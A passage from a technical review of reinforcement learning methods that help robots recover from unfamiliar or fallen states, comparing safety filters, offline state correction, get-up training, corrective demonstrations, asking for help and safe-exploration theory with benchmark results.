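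4. B learns to be negative in the predicted states and positive in the recorded ones. A third part of the training loss penalises B when the recorded actions break the filter's condition.

They tested the filter on two simulated tasks using only camera images. In the navigation task, a round robot had to reach a target in a room with an obstacle. In the other, a car had to get through a corridor with four right-angle turns, but its controller always drove straight. The table shows the share of time spent in collision (or outside the room, in the navigation task) over 20 runs. The intervention score is the sum of the squared differences between the controller's actions and the filtered ones.

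| Filter | Navigation: collisions | Navigation: intervention | Driving: collisions | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Limit on unlikely actions | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Limit on ensemble disagreement | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

The last two rows show results for the threshold that gave the fewest collisions of the three the researchers tried. The barrier function did better than the limit on unlikely actions and interfered much less, even though it used only images and the limit used the true state.

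The ensemble hardly helped. It applied the controller's original action whenever none of 200 random alternatives passed its threshold, which may have happened often in the driving task. It also predicted only one step ahead, so this result is little evidence about planners that penalise uncertainty over more steps.

Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee. The usual proof for barrier functions requires the conditions on B to hold everywhere, but their training checks them only at a limited number of points.

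### After a push

These methods give little guidance to a robot that has already been pushed into an unfamiliar state. An uncertainty penalty can't distinguish well between plans if the model is very uncertain about all of them. It may even favour lying still, since the result of not moving is easy to predict.

The Lyapunov density model has a more basic problem. Suppose the robot on the floor in the example above can also push itself up, which returns it to walking in one step. If pushing up and lying still are equally rare in the recordings, they have the same E. They also have the same G, because G keeps only the worst value, which both actions incur immediately. Minimising G therefore gives the policy no incentive to get up. If pushing up is rarer than lying still, minimising G favours staying on the floor. SeRO's recovery reward avoids this by adding up the penalty over time, so getting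 up sooner reduces the total penalty.

In theory, a barrier function does better because it pushes the robot back towards familiar states. If B is −0.2 in the earlier example, the filter's condition requires B to rise by at least 0.2 per second. But Castañeda and colleagues enforce this condition only on recorded states, and their examples of unfamiliar states are all a single step away from the recordings. The filter might correct a small stumble, but there is no reason to expect B to be accurate for a robot lying on its back.

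Kim and colleagues therefore call their method "orthogonal and complementary" to prevention. A robot could use both, though an engineer would probably have to switch off the filter during retraining. Otherwise, the filter could block the unfamiliar movements the robot needs to get up.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from recorded steps and doesn't act until training is over. This is useful when mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or driving. But the critic's target includes its own estimate for the next action, which the new policy chooses, and that estimate may be far too high if the recordings don't contain the action. When it is, the policy learns to prefer the action, and the agent can't correct the error by trying it during training.

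*LASER* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a support constraint, which limits the new policy to actions that the behaviour policy (whatever produced the recordings) might have taken. Many methods approximate this constraint by penalising the new policy for differing from the behaviour policy, but engineers must tune the penalty's size for each task and dataset.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, works on the critic instead. It adds this term to the critic's loss:

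α[Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_data)],

where a_π is the new policy's action and a_data is the recorded one. Minimising this term lowers the estimate for the policy's action and raises the estimate for the recorded action, so an action that isn't in the data needs strong evidence in its favour.

*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses density models to keep policy updates within regions the data covers well. The method beat other offline methods on standard benchmarks, and on medical data it improved clinical measures while achieving competitive reward.

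These methods discourage unfamiliar actions, but the agent can still end up in an unfamiliar state after training. A robot trained with CQL has no examples to follow if somebody bumps into it.

### Recovery without a recovery reward

In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) teach an agent to correct such disturbances using only recorded data. Their method, Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), trains the policy to imitate examples of corrective actions instead of using a recovery reward.

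1. For each recorded step from s to s′, OSR makes a copy with a slightly disturbed starting state, ŝ = s + βε. Here ε is random noise from a standard bell curve, and β sets its size. The copy keeps the original action, reward and next state.
2. An inverse dynamics model, I, learns to predict the action that leads from one given state to another. It trains on the original steps and the disturbed copies.
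3. The inverse model receives the disturbed state ŝ and the familiar next state s′, and proposes an action to get from one to the other.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that have high Q-values and resemble these proposals.

The policy's loss is

L = −Q(s̃, a) + λ · KL(I(·|s̃, s′) ‖ π(·|s̃)),

averaged over the data, where s̃ is either an original or a disturbed state. (The published formula omits the minus sign before Q, which must be a misprint.) The KL divergence also appears in SeRO's penalty for forgetting, but there it compares the policy with its own earlier version. Here, minimising it amounts to imitating the inverse model's proposals.

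The disturbed copies don't contain true corrections. Suppose a cart's position changes by the size of its action, and a recorded action of 1 moved it from 0 to 1. If the noise shifts the starting point to 0.1, the cart needs an action of 0.9 to reach 1, but the action in the copy is still 1. The inverse model can learn the right action if the recordings include many other steps from nearby positions, because the errors in the copies then mostly average out. Without those steps, it has only the wrong action to learn from. OSR therefore needs good data around any state it is supposed to correct.

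A variant called OSR-v puts the correction into the critic. It replaces CQL's term with

Q(s̃, a_π) − Q(s̃, a_I),

where a_I is the inverse model's proposal. Minimising this lowers the value of the policy's current action and raises the value of the corrective one, so the policy comes to prefer the correction. OSR-v has fewer settings to tune because it doesn't need a separate imitation loss. On undisturbed states, its term is equivalent to CQL's.

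Jiang and colleagues also prove that the policy that best matches the inverse model at ŝ is the one whose next states best match those the behaviour policy reached from s. So after a small disturbance, an agent trained with OSR should end up where it would have gone anyway.

The theorem assumes that the disturbance is small, that transition probabilities change smoothly between nearby states, and that the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching any state from any other in a single step. The last assumption is false for most robots, since a robot on its back can't be upright a twentieth of a second later. The proof shows that each objective lies between slightly altered versions of the other, which doesn't strictly establish that the two objectives have the same solution. It is probably best to treat the theorem as an approximation for small disturbances.

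### How well OSR corrects disturbances

Jiang and colleagues tested OSR on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. D4RL scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Across 15 datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, OSR averaged 76.7 and OSR-v 78.9, compared with 66.5 for CQL and 70.2 for SDC, an earlier correction method that has to predict the next state. On six datasets in which Ant moves through a maze, OSR averaged 64.3, only slightly more than IQL, a method with no state correction, which averaged 63.0.

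Unlike these tests, a second experiment deliberately disturbed the robots, which makes it more relevant here. The researchers made the robots take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, then let the policy continue. The table shows the average scores over four seeds after 20 random actions, with the drop from the undisturbed score in brackets.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.1 (33%) | 83.3 (18%) | 91.7 (3%) | 79.8 (20%) |
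| Walker2D | 52.0 (47%) | 95.6 (9%) | 110.1 (4%) | 106.7 (6%) |
| Hopper | 54.4 (51%) | 89.2 (21%) | 106.1 (6%) | 105.6 (7%) |

OSR performed much better than CQL and somewhat better than SDC under the largest disturbance. After only five random actions, OSR and SDC both lost less than 3% of their scores, so OSR's advantage over SDC appears mainly after larger disturbances. OSR-v did well on two robots but lost a fifth of its score on HalfCheetah.

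The noise in training has to be very small. On one Hopper dataset, OSR scored 113.0 when β was 0.001 but only 17.4 when it was 0.01, far below CQL's 111.0. With too much noise, the copied actions are probably so wrong for their starting states that imitating them ruins the policy. So an engineer can't prepare a robot for a fall just by increasing the noise.

### Aiming for better states

OSR guides the agent towards the next state in the recordings, whether or not that state is good. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this with SCAS, which guides the agent from unfamiliar states towards familiar states with high estimated value. QWALE similarly uses a critic to favour the better part of a robot's past experience, but SCAS learns entirely offline. Mao and colleagues argue that the same mechanism also discourages unfamiliar actions. They use one set of hyperparameters for all their tasks.

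Two of OSR's three authors helped develop a more recent method, DASP. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that matching particular next states is too restrictive, because a robot can return safely in many ways. DASP instead rewards any action that is likely to lead to a common state. A single model predicts the next state and estimates how common it is in the recordings. The policy then maximises

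Q(s, a) + α · R(ŝ, â),

where a is its action in a recorded state, â is its action in a disturbed copy ŝ, and R is the density score of the predicted next state. DASP caps the score at a threshold, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out the most typical state once its state is common enough.

The researchers call this "an additional reward mechanism", but it differs from a recovery reward like SeRO's. The critic learns only from recorded task rewards, not from R, so R scores one step without affecting the estimated value of later ones. A recovery reward trains the critic, which can then learn that an awkward movement now will help the robot stand up 50 steps later.

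The table shows average scores from the DASP paper. The OSR version in the first column of scores uses ten critics, but its maze score matches the one Jiang, Yao and Tan reported for ordinary OSR.

| Method | HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.4 | 36.3 |
| SDC | 70.2 | 48.2 |
| SCAS | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| OSR | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| DASP | 89.0 | 68.6 |

DASP has the highest average on the first three robots but is level with SCAS in the mazes. Small differences mean little because results for the same method vary so much between papers. CQL's average in the mazes is 50.6 in the OSR paper and 36.3 in the DASP paper, and SDC's is 61.2 in one and 48.2 in the other. SCAS scores about 10 points below OSR on the first three robots, but OSR's ten critics probably account for much of that gap, since ordinary OSR averaged only 76.7 in its own paper. In the mazes, SCAS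 is about 4 points ahead of OSR.

### Offline correction and retraining

Offline correction is much safer than retraining because the robot takes no risks while it learns. The robot is also ready to respond as soon as someone bumps into it. With SeRO or LaMOuR, the robot has to practise in the unfamiliar state first and could damage itself or something nearby.

However, offline correction works only near the recorded data. OSR, SCAS and DASP create unfamiliar states by adding a little noise to familiar ones, and they teach corrections meant to bring the agent back in a single step. A robot lying upside down needs many steps to turn over, and the first few may not bring it any closer to a familiar state. If no recording shows a robot getting up, the data contain little information about how to do it. SeRO's agents discovered how to get up because they could try movements and see what happened.

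*RAD* (2025) provides some evidence that offline methods can cope with larger changes. The method finds promising states in the recordings and uses them as targets. In one test, the researchers removed every recording in which the Ant robot entered one corner of a maze, then started the robot in that corner. RAD coped better than the other methods they tried. But the test was much easier than recovering from a fall, because only the robot's location was new. It was still on its feet and could use the same walking movements as before.

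The two approaches could work well together. An offline method could teach a robot to correct small stumbles before anyone switches it on, and retraining could handle the rarer cases when it falls. The engineer would still need to test the offline corrections carefully, because a robot trained only on recordings first tries them when something has already gone wrong.

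## Training on failures in advance, adapting, and asking for help

The most direct way to prepare a robot for falls is to include them in its training, as Fu and colleagues did with ReLoco. Training in a simulator gives the robot plenty of experience on the floor, which offline correction can't provide, and failed attempts break nothing. But someone has to foresee a failure to include it in the training.

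### Learning to get up before deployment

Roboticists trained four-legged robots to get up in this way before they did the same with human-sized ones. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, to get up. They cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, where 26 of 46 trials included a fall and 25 of those falls required human help.

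Getting up is harder to reward than walking. A walking robot makes measurable progress within a few dozen simulation steps, but a robot getting up may have to tilt its torso down for seconds before raising it. A reward for height can therefore drop while the robot is getting up.

HumanUP, a method by He and colleagues, trains a robot to get up in two stages. In the first, the robot starts from one standard lying pose and has few limits on how violently it can move. It earns reward for raising its head and torso, being upright, standing on its feet and moving both sides of its body alike. It learns a motion that gets it up in less than a second, which would be unsafe on a real robot. In the second stage, the researchers slow this motion down eightfold and train a second policy to follow it, with strong penalties for jerky or forceful movements. This policy practises on flat, rough and sloping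 ground, from thousands of different poses. The researchers created these poses by setting the joints at random, dropping the simulated robot from half a metre and letting it settle.

The first-stage rewards make standing up worth far more than bobbing up and down on the floor, although one of them looks exploitable. The robot earns 1 on every step in which its torso rises and loses nothing when its torso sinks, so it could collect that reward by bobbing, like the bicycle in Klassen's example. But the reward for head height, 5(eʰ − 1), is about 0.5 when the head is 0.1 metres from the ground and 10 at 1.1 metres.

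In simulation, the robot got up from its back in 95.3% of trials and rolled from its front onto its back in 94.4%. These rates fell to 65.4% and 37.3% when He and colleagues trained it from only one pose of each kind. This drop is a reason for caution about SeRO and LaMOuR, whose robots each practised from a single kind of fallen position.

HumanUP got the real robot up in 78.3% of attempts across six surfaces, including snow and a grassy slope, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller. It rolled the robot over in 98.3% of attempts. But a version trained with a simplified model of the robot's shape failed all five real trials on flat ground, despite getting up in 94.0% of simulated trials. Success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real robot, and SeRO's agents have never been tested on one.

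### Walls, slopes and a helping force

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained the same model of robot without first recording a motion for it to follow. Their method, HoST, starts the robot on flat ground, against a raised platform, against a wall or on a slope.

To help with exploration, the simulator pulls the robot upwards with 200 newtons, a little under 60% of its weight. The pull acts only once the trunk is nearly vertical, and it weakens by 20 newtons each time the robot ends an episode with its head high enough. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand up only from the platform, where it doesn't have to start from a fully fallen position.

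HoST's reward has more than 25 terms in four groups: getting up, moving in an acceptable style, avoiding strain, and standing still afterwards. Each group has its own critic, and the method puts the critics' outputs on a common scale before combining them. With a single critic and the same rewards, the robot never stood up. Separate critics might also make λ easier to choose in LaMOuR.

The full method succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of simulated trials, depending on the terrain, and in all 20 trials on the real robot. The real robot's true success rate could still be lower, since a robot that succeeds 86% of the time would pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues also found that training from face-up and face-down positions together made performance worse, so training on an additional foreseen failure can interfere with learning to recover from the others.

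### Getting out from under a table

HumanUP and HoST both assume there is room to stand. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to get up when something is lying on it or blocking the way above it. The robot uses only measurements of its own joints, rotation and orientation, without cameras or touch sensors.

The robot first learns to get up on open ground, then to do so smoothly. In the last stage, half of the training environments have a plate above the robot. Some plates can be pushed aside, while others can only be lifted, so the robot has to move sideways to escape. The other half remain open ground, so the robot keeps practicing the original skill.

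The main new reward is for making room. For each part of the body under the plate, the simulator calculates the shortest horizontal distance to the plate's edge, and D is the sum of these distances. The robot earns reward only when D falls below its lowest value so far in the episode. If D falls from a previous low of 0.35 metres to 0.34, the reward before weighting is 0.01/0.025 = 0.4, as long as both hands are supporting the robot. If the robot slides back and repeats the movement, it earns nothing more. This removes the incentive to go in circles, though gains and losses don't cancel exactly as they would with a potential-based reward. The reward also doesn't specify which way the robot should crawl.

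Lu and colleagues also ran HoST and HumanUP in their simulator, without retraining them. The table shows success rates over 1,024 trials on open ground and 512 under each kind of plate.

| Method | Open ground | Plate that only lifts | Plate that moves freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | 97.6% | 34.4% | 74.4% |
| HoST | 98.7% | 59.8% | 80.9% |
| ROOF | 100.0% | 88.5% | 98.6% |

HumanUP and HoST do very well on the falls they were trained on but much worse when there is an obstacle that was absent from training. But training with the obstacle isn't enough on its own. When Lu and colleagues removed the reward for making room, their robot succeeded in only 18.9% of trials under the plate that only lifts. HoST did better without ever training with a plate, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

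On the real robot, ROOF succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts across seven kinds of obstacle. The robot got out from under a table in 27 of 35 attempts, but from under a board and a ladder in only 7 of 29. In the ladder failures, the robot's arm could slip between two rungs, and a rung then hooked its forearm as it rose. The training plates had no rungs, so the robot had never practised freeing a trapped arm.

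### Corrective examples for robot arms

Engineers can use a robot arm's own mistakes to choose which failures it should practise. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLA policies, which learn mainly from successful demonstrations.

1. The policy attempts its task 100 times. At each failure, the system records how far the gripper was from the object, or the object from its target, in three directions and in rotation.
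2. For each stage of the task, the system fits a probability distribution to these errors.
3. It draws new errors from the distributions, applies them in the simulator and lets the physics play out, so that an object may slip or tip over.
4. A motion planner demonstrates how to correct each resulting state. For a real robot, a person does this by remote control.
5. The policy trains on its usual demonstrations plus 50 short corrections for each type of error in simulation, or 20 on the real robot.

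During operation, a monitor uses camera images and estimated depth to check the positions of the gripper and the objects at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes. If something is wrong, it gives the same policy a different instruction, such as to grasp the object again, rather than switching to a separate recovery policy. The monitor was right in 93.8% of checks and took 0.24 seconds, compared with 71.4% and 3.4 seconds for a vision-language model doing the same job.

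On seven difficult two-armed tasks in simulation, CARE raised the success rate of a VLA policy called π0 from 39.6% to 60.7%. On four tasks with real robot arms, CARE raised the rate from 30.8% to 50.0%, while FailSafe, an earlier recovery method, reached 36.3%. The original policy had received the same number of extra demonstrations of ordinary work, so the gains don't come from more data alone.

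CARE's monitor and corrective data work best together. On five simulated tasks, π0 succeeded in 31.6% of trials with neither, 35.8% with only the monitor, 40.8% with only the corrective data, and 54.8% with both. This makes sense, because the monitor can signal for a correction, but the policy has to be able to carry it out. Drawing the practice errors from the robot's own failures also helped. On a similar set of tasks, average success was 56.6% with these errors and 44.4% when Xiao and colleagues drew errors evenly from the same range instead.

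They also built a test that starts in the middle of a failure. It covers 36 kinds of failure, using mistakes that several ordinary policies made. For this test, the original π0 and the CARE version trained on the same corrective examples, so any difference comes from the monitor and its instructions. CARE raised recovery from 38.8% to 57.2% on failures that usually need one correction, although more than half of that gain came from one task, lifting a pot. On harder failures, such as an object that has tipped over or blocks the target, recovery rose only from 15.8% to 21.2%.

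A hundred trial runs can also miss rare failures. A mistake that happens in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in them. CARE is therefore best suited to mistakes that a robot makes often, because the trials may contain no examples of an unexpected accident to learn from.

### Choosing which conditions to add

Engineers can vary the simulator's physical properties as well as the starting positions. This is called domain randomisation, and the properties change from one episode to the next so that the policy has to work under many conditions. For HoST, Huang and colleagues varied the friction, added up to 5 kg to the robot's trunk or removed up to 2 kg, and delayed its commands by up to 0.1 seconds. Engineers hope that the ranges they choose include the real robot's conditions. A range that is too narrow may exclude them, but widening it too far wastes training on conditions the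 robot will never meet.

UARL, a method by Danesh and colleagues that trains critics to disagree about altered physics, gives engineers a way to decide how wide the range should be. If the critics disagree too much about recordings from the place where the robot will work, the engineer adds the altered conditions to normal training, widens the range again, and trains the policy further. This repeats until the critics' disagreement about the recordings is low enough.

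Unlike SeRO, UARL uses uncertainty to make more conditions familiar before the robot starts work. The robot doesn't have to practise in the real environment, although someone still has to collect the recordings there safely.

If an engineer varies the mass when the real problem is a slippery floor, the critics may keep disagreeing however wide the range gets. Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping in that case and reconsidering the randomisation or the recordings. The recordings also limit which problems the method can find. Recordings from a cautious controller that never falls contain no fallen states, so low disagreement does not show whether the robot can get up.

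### Adapting without retraining

Some unfamiliar situations differ from familiar ones in a simple way that the robot can correct for immediately. In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind ReCoVLA) train a policy for a robot arm together with a model that predicts the robot's next sensor readings. If the actual readings differ too much from the prediction, the robot stops and checks whether an object has moved.

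If someone pushes a mug 10 cm to the left, the arm first moves the same distance in the same direction. The policy then stops using real observations and works from predicted ones, in which the mug has not moved. Because the arm has shifted by the same amount as the mug, the actions that would have grasped the mug in its old position now grasp it in its new one. The arm then carries the mug 10 cm back to the right, and the policy returns to real observations once they match the predictions again.

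In simulated tasks with displaced objects, the method succeeded in 73.8% of trials, compared with 23.9% for a version that tracked the objects but didn't use predicted observations. On a real arm, the figures were 83.3% and 3.3%. The robot needs no retraining, but the correction works only because moving the arm can cancel out the objects' displacement. It wouldn't help a walking robot that has fallen over, because no similar shift would make lying on the floor look like walking.

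### Stopping and asking for help

A robot that isn't prepared for a situation can also stop and leave the decision to someone else. This needs no recovery skill, but the robot has to recognise that it needs help, which is especially difficult when it seems to be working normally.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend (*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). During training, the unintended goal led to the same behaviour as the intended one, so nobody noticed the difference, whereas an overturned Ant fails visibly.

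*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. In training, it sometimes had a partner that took the correct route, and it learned to follow the partner. This works well until the partner takes a wrong route.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar failure in *CoinRun*, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training but could be anywhere in testing, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going right.

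The researchers trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next action. The researchers used 1,000 levels to test each method of deciding when to ask, and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

Five of the methods measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. With each of them, the agent got the coin more often than an agent that never asked for help. But it mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had already passed the coin. Two other methods used an anomaly detector to score how unusual the game image or the agent's internal representation of it was. These worked better, especially with the internal representation.

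However, asking for help at random moments clearly worked better than all five methods based on action uncertainty, and about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many of them came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

Trinh and colleagues wanted to know why the agent didn't ask for help when it met the coin, so they trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first received the game image. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. During training, the coin was always at the far right, where the level ended, so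 the agent could earn its reward without learning to recognise it.

The evidence comes from one game, and the network may contain some information about the coin that the second system didn't learn to use. But the result suggests a serious problem for SeRO, which uses the policy's own encoder to calculate its uncertainty distance. If the encoder ignores a feature that didn't matter in training, a change in that feature won't make the state look unfamiliar. The robot would get no recovery reward, and SeRO would penalise it for departing from its old, wrong behaviour.

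A method trained specifically to decide when to ask for help can do better than asking at random. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents R2-VLA, a robot policy that looks up relevant demonstrations and uses a separately trained predictor to estimate how uncertain its actions are. Its average success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than with random requests made at the same rate. R2-VLA also did better than a version that measured the spread of the policy's own action probabilities, which is similar to one of the weak methods in CoinRun.

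The help can also become training data. *RECALL* (2026) finds that demonstrations collected in states where a VLA policy was uncertain improve the policy more than demonstrations collected without such guidance. Mixing old data into the training was the most reliable method tested for preventing forgetting. The Technical University of Munich describes a similar robot in idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026). It stops when it is unsure, and a researcher then works through the movement with it. The university says this reduces training by up to 20%, but the announcement gives no success rates.

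Asking for help suits a robot arm at a workbench, which can usually wait for a response. A robot that is losing its balance doesn't have time to wait, and a robot alone in a building may have nobody to ask.

### What each approach needs

The table compares these approaches with the recovery rewards in SeRO and LaMOuR. An engineer can combine several of them, for example by training a robot to get up from ordinary falls and letting it call for help with anything else. A recovery reward is most useful when a failure is unexpected, no helper is available and the robot has time to practise.

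| Approach | Failures to foresee | Demonstrations | Helper during the failure | Retraining after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get-up training | Starting positions and obstacles | None, or recordings of human movement | No | No |
| CARE | Failures that appear in trial runs | Normal work and corrections | No | No |
| Domain randomisation | Physical properties that may change | None, but UARL needs recordings from the target environment | No | No |
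| Predicted observations | Objects that may move | Normal work | No | No |
| Asking for help | None | None for the request itself | Yes | Optional |
| Recovery reward | None | None | No, but someone has to start the retraining | Yes |

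## When returning to familiar states is costly, unsafe or impossible

A recovery reward helps a robot only after long practice. In LaMOuR's experiments, Kim and colleagues used from 1 million retraining steps for the simpler robots to 4 million for the humanoid. At 50 actions per second, 1 million steps take about 5.6 hours and 4 million take about 22 hours. Ant takes only 20 actions per second, so the same number of steps would take longer.

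### Practising on a real robot

Each retraining episode starts with the robot back in its failed position. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, 1 million steps include at least 1,000 of these resets. A simulator does them instantly and can run faster than real time. With a real Ant, somebody would have to turn the robot onto its back each time.

A robot in the field could skip most resets, because it needs to get up only once before it can go back to work. But resets also limit the harm that a bad attempt can do. Without a reset, a robot that rolls under a table on its third attempt has to start its fourth from there. The risk of damage also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of breaking a leg (an invented figure), the robot would have a 63% chance of breaking at least one in 1,000 attempts.

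A more efficient learning algorithm can greatly cut the time. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) taught a real four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour, without a simulator or resets. Their algorithm, Dreamer, learns a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions, and practises largely on those predictions. When they later pushed the robot, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand the pushes or quickly get back up. So retraining on a real robot is possible, at least for a small one. But this robot started with no skills, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have kept an existing skill. Kim and colleagues state that SeRO works with any policy-gradient algorithm, so replacing SAC with an algorithm like Dreamer seems worth trying.

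Without such an algorithm, a deployed robot could retrain in a simulator that reproduces its situation. Simulating the situation is fairly easy for a robot lying on a flat floor, but much harder for one under a collapsed shelf of unknown weight. Even on flat ground, a skill that works in simulation can fail on the real robot, as it did for one version of He and colleagues' humanoid.

The robot could also learn to recover before it is deployed. Shithil and Liu chose this for SEVI because recovery happens close to failure, where trial and error can damage the robot or force a person to step in. They also keep the recovery policy close to the movements people demonstrated, which makes it more predictable but less likely to get the robot out of an accident that nobody demonstrated.

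### Dangerous places and dangerous routes

Even when practice is easy, a familiar state may be a bad place to go. For example, a robot might learn to walk in a simulator, on a narrow walkway with a drop on one side. A simulated fall only ends the episode, so the robot may spend thousands of steps near the edge. On a real walkway, those states would be just as familiar but much more dangerous, and SeRO's reward would guide a stumbling robot to the edge as readily as to the middle.

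An engineer can add a safety cost to the recovery reward:

r = −λ · d(s′) − μ · c(s′).

Here d is the uncertainty distance, c is the estimated risk of the next state, and μ is the weight on that risk. A safety critic could estimate c if its training included falls from the walkway. The task reward needs the same risk penalty, or the penalty would no longer apply once the robot reached a familiar state at the edge.

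The route to a safe state can also be dangerous. Suppose a robot is lying on its back at the top of a staircase. If it rolls towards the stairs, it can be upright in 20 steps, but it has a 10% chance of falling down them and breaking. Rolling the other way takes 60 steps and is safe. Assume an average uncertainty distance of 0.5 on both routes, λ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a task reward of 5 per step. If a broken robot receives no further reward, the expected return is 359 for the risky route and 251 for the safe one. The robot would choose the safe route only if the chance of breaking were above 36%. With a 10% chance, the penalty for breaking would have to be at least about 1,300 for the robot to choose the safe route.

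SeRO also removes an incentive to move gently, because Ant's small penalties for large torques and hard contacts are part of the task reward, which is switched off in unfamiliar states. This may be why Ant learned to turn over by hitting the floor with its legs, a harmless method in a simulator that could crack a real robot's leg.

Keeping those penalties on during recovery is an easy fix, but they can be too strong. In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues trained Ant's recovery policy with a penalty of half the sum of the squared torque commands. At full torque on all eight joints, the penalty is 4 per step, while the standard bonus for being healthy is 1. They attribute the policy's weakness to the penalty rather than a lack of training, because stabilising Ant takes the forceful movements that the penalty discourages.

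An engineer can limit danger instead of penalizing it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to have a route back to a known safe starting state that passes only through states it can trust to be safe. The paper proves that, with high probability, every state the agent visits meets a chosen safety limit. But the guarantee depends on starting in a safe state, and a robot at the top of a staircase may already have left the safe region.

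### Harmless novelty and permanent change

An unfamiliar state can also be harmless. *InFeR* (2025) presents a navigation robot that marks the unfamiliar parts of its camera image and moves away from them. It can turn left, turn right or backtrack through known safe states. If it is still somewhere unfamiliar after a set number of tries, it stops and asks for help. Moving away is sensible when the unfamiliar area is a ditch, but the robot might also retreat from a harmless new rug.

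A recovery reward could make that retreat a habit. In ReCoVLA's tests, a robot arm that had practised with a pumpkin had to sort a tomato. If its recovery reward had measured how familiar the camera image looked, the arm could have earned reward by pushing the tomato out of view. Hu and colleagues avoided this by rewarding progress on the task itself.

One remedy is to let the original policy continue for a while, slowly if possible, and retrain only if it does badly. Haarnoja and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, had trained only on flat ground but walked up a slope without further training. The tomato posed no danger, yet the original policy never completed that task. A trial run would have distinguished these two cases, while a measure of novelty might not. But a trial run is acceptable only if failure would do little harm, and a robot can't judge that from novelty either. LaMOuR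 at least checks whether the robot can do its task, not whether the state is new.

After a permanent change, the robot may have no familiar state to return to. Suppose one of Ant's legs breaks, locking the knee at an angle that never occurred in training. If the uncertainty distance can't fall below 0.4 and the threshold for familiar states is 0.3 (invented values), the robot loses at least 0.4λ on every step. At best, it learns to hold its least unfamiliar posture, and it never receives a reward for walking.

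A robot with a permanently damaged leg may be unable to return to familiar states, so it needs to learn to limp. An engineer could set a time limit on recovery and then restore the task reward in every state. QWALE keeps the task reward on throughout, and it performed well in a permanent crosswind.

A slippery floor causes the opposite problem. The robot's posture and speed may look normal until it begins to fall, so SeRO treats the state as familiar and penalises any change to a gait that no longer works. Comparing predicted and actual movements would be more likely to reveal the new friction, but the engineer would then have to reduce the penalty so the robot could learn a new gait.

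### Whether a way back exists

Kim and colleagues limit their claims for SeRO to unfamiliar states that the robot is physically able to leave. The uncertainty distance can't distinguish these from states the robot can't leave. An overturned Ant and an Ant with dead motors could have the same uncertainty distance, and both would begin retraining, although only the first could recover.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) formally defines recoverability. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Many learning algorithms assume ergodicity, but most physical systems don't satisfy it. For example, a crashed helicopter can't repair itself and take off again.

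They therefore judge a policy by whether the robot could get home if someone recalled it at a random time T. The policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching s₀ from s_T] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is the home state and s_T is the robot's state when the recall comes. The average covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how its environment works.

The same return policy has to work across all the environments the robot considers possible. Suppose a room has two doors, one leading home and the other into a trap, and the robot has no idea which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it. A fallen robot can face the same problem, since it may be physically able to get up without knowing a safe way to do so.

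The definition applies to whole policies rather than single states because the overall risk depends on how often the robot takes a risky action. A 5% chance of getting stuck may be reasonable for one crossing of loose gravel, but the robot has only a 36% chance of making 20 crossings without getting stuck.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They use a stricter condition that is quick to check because it treats uncertain moves as riskier than they are. In one example, the method treated a robot's 20% chance of losing its way back as about 40%.

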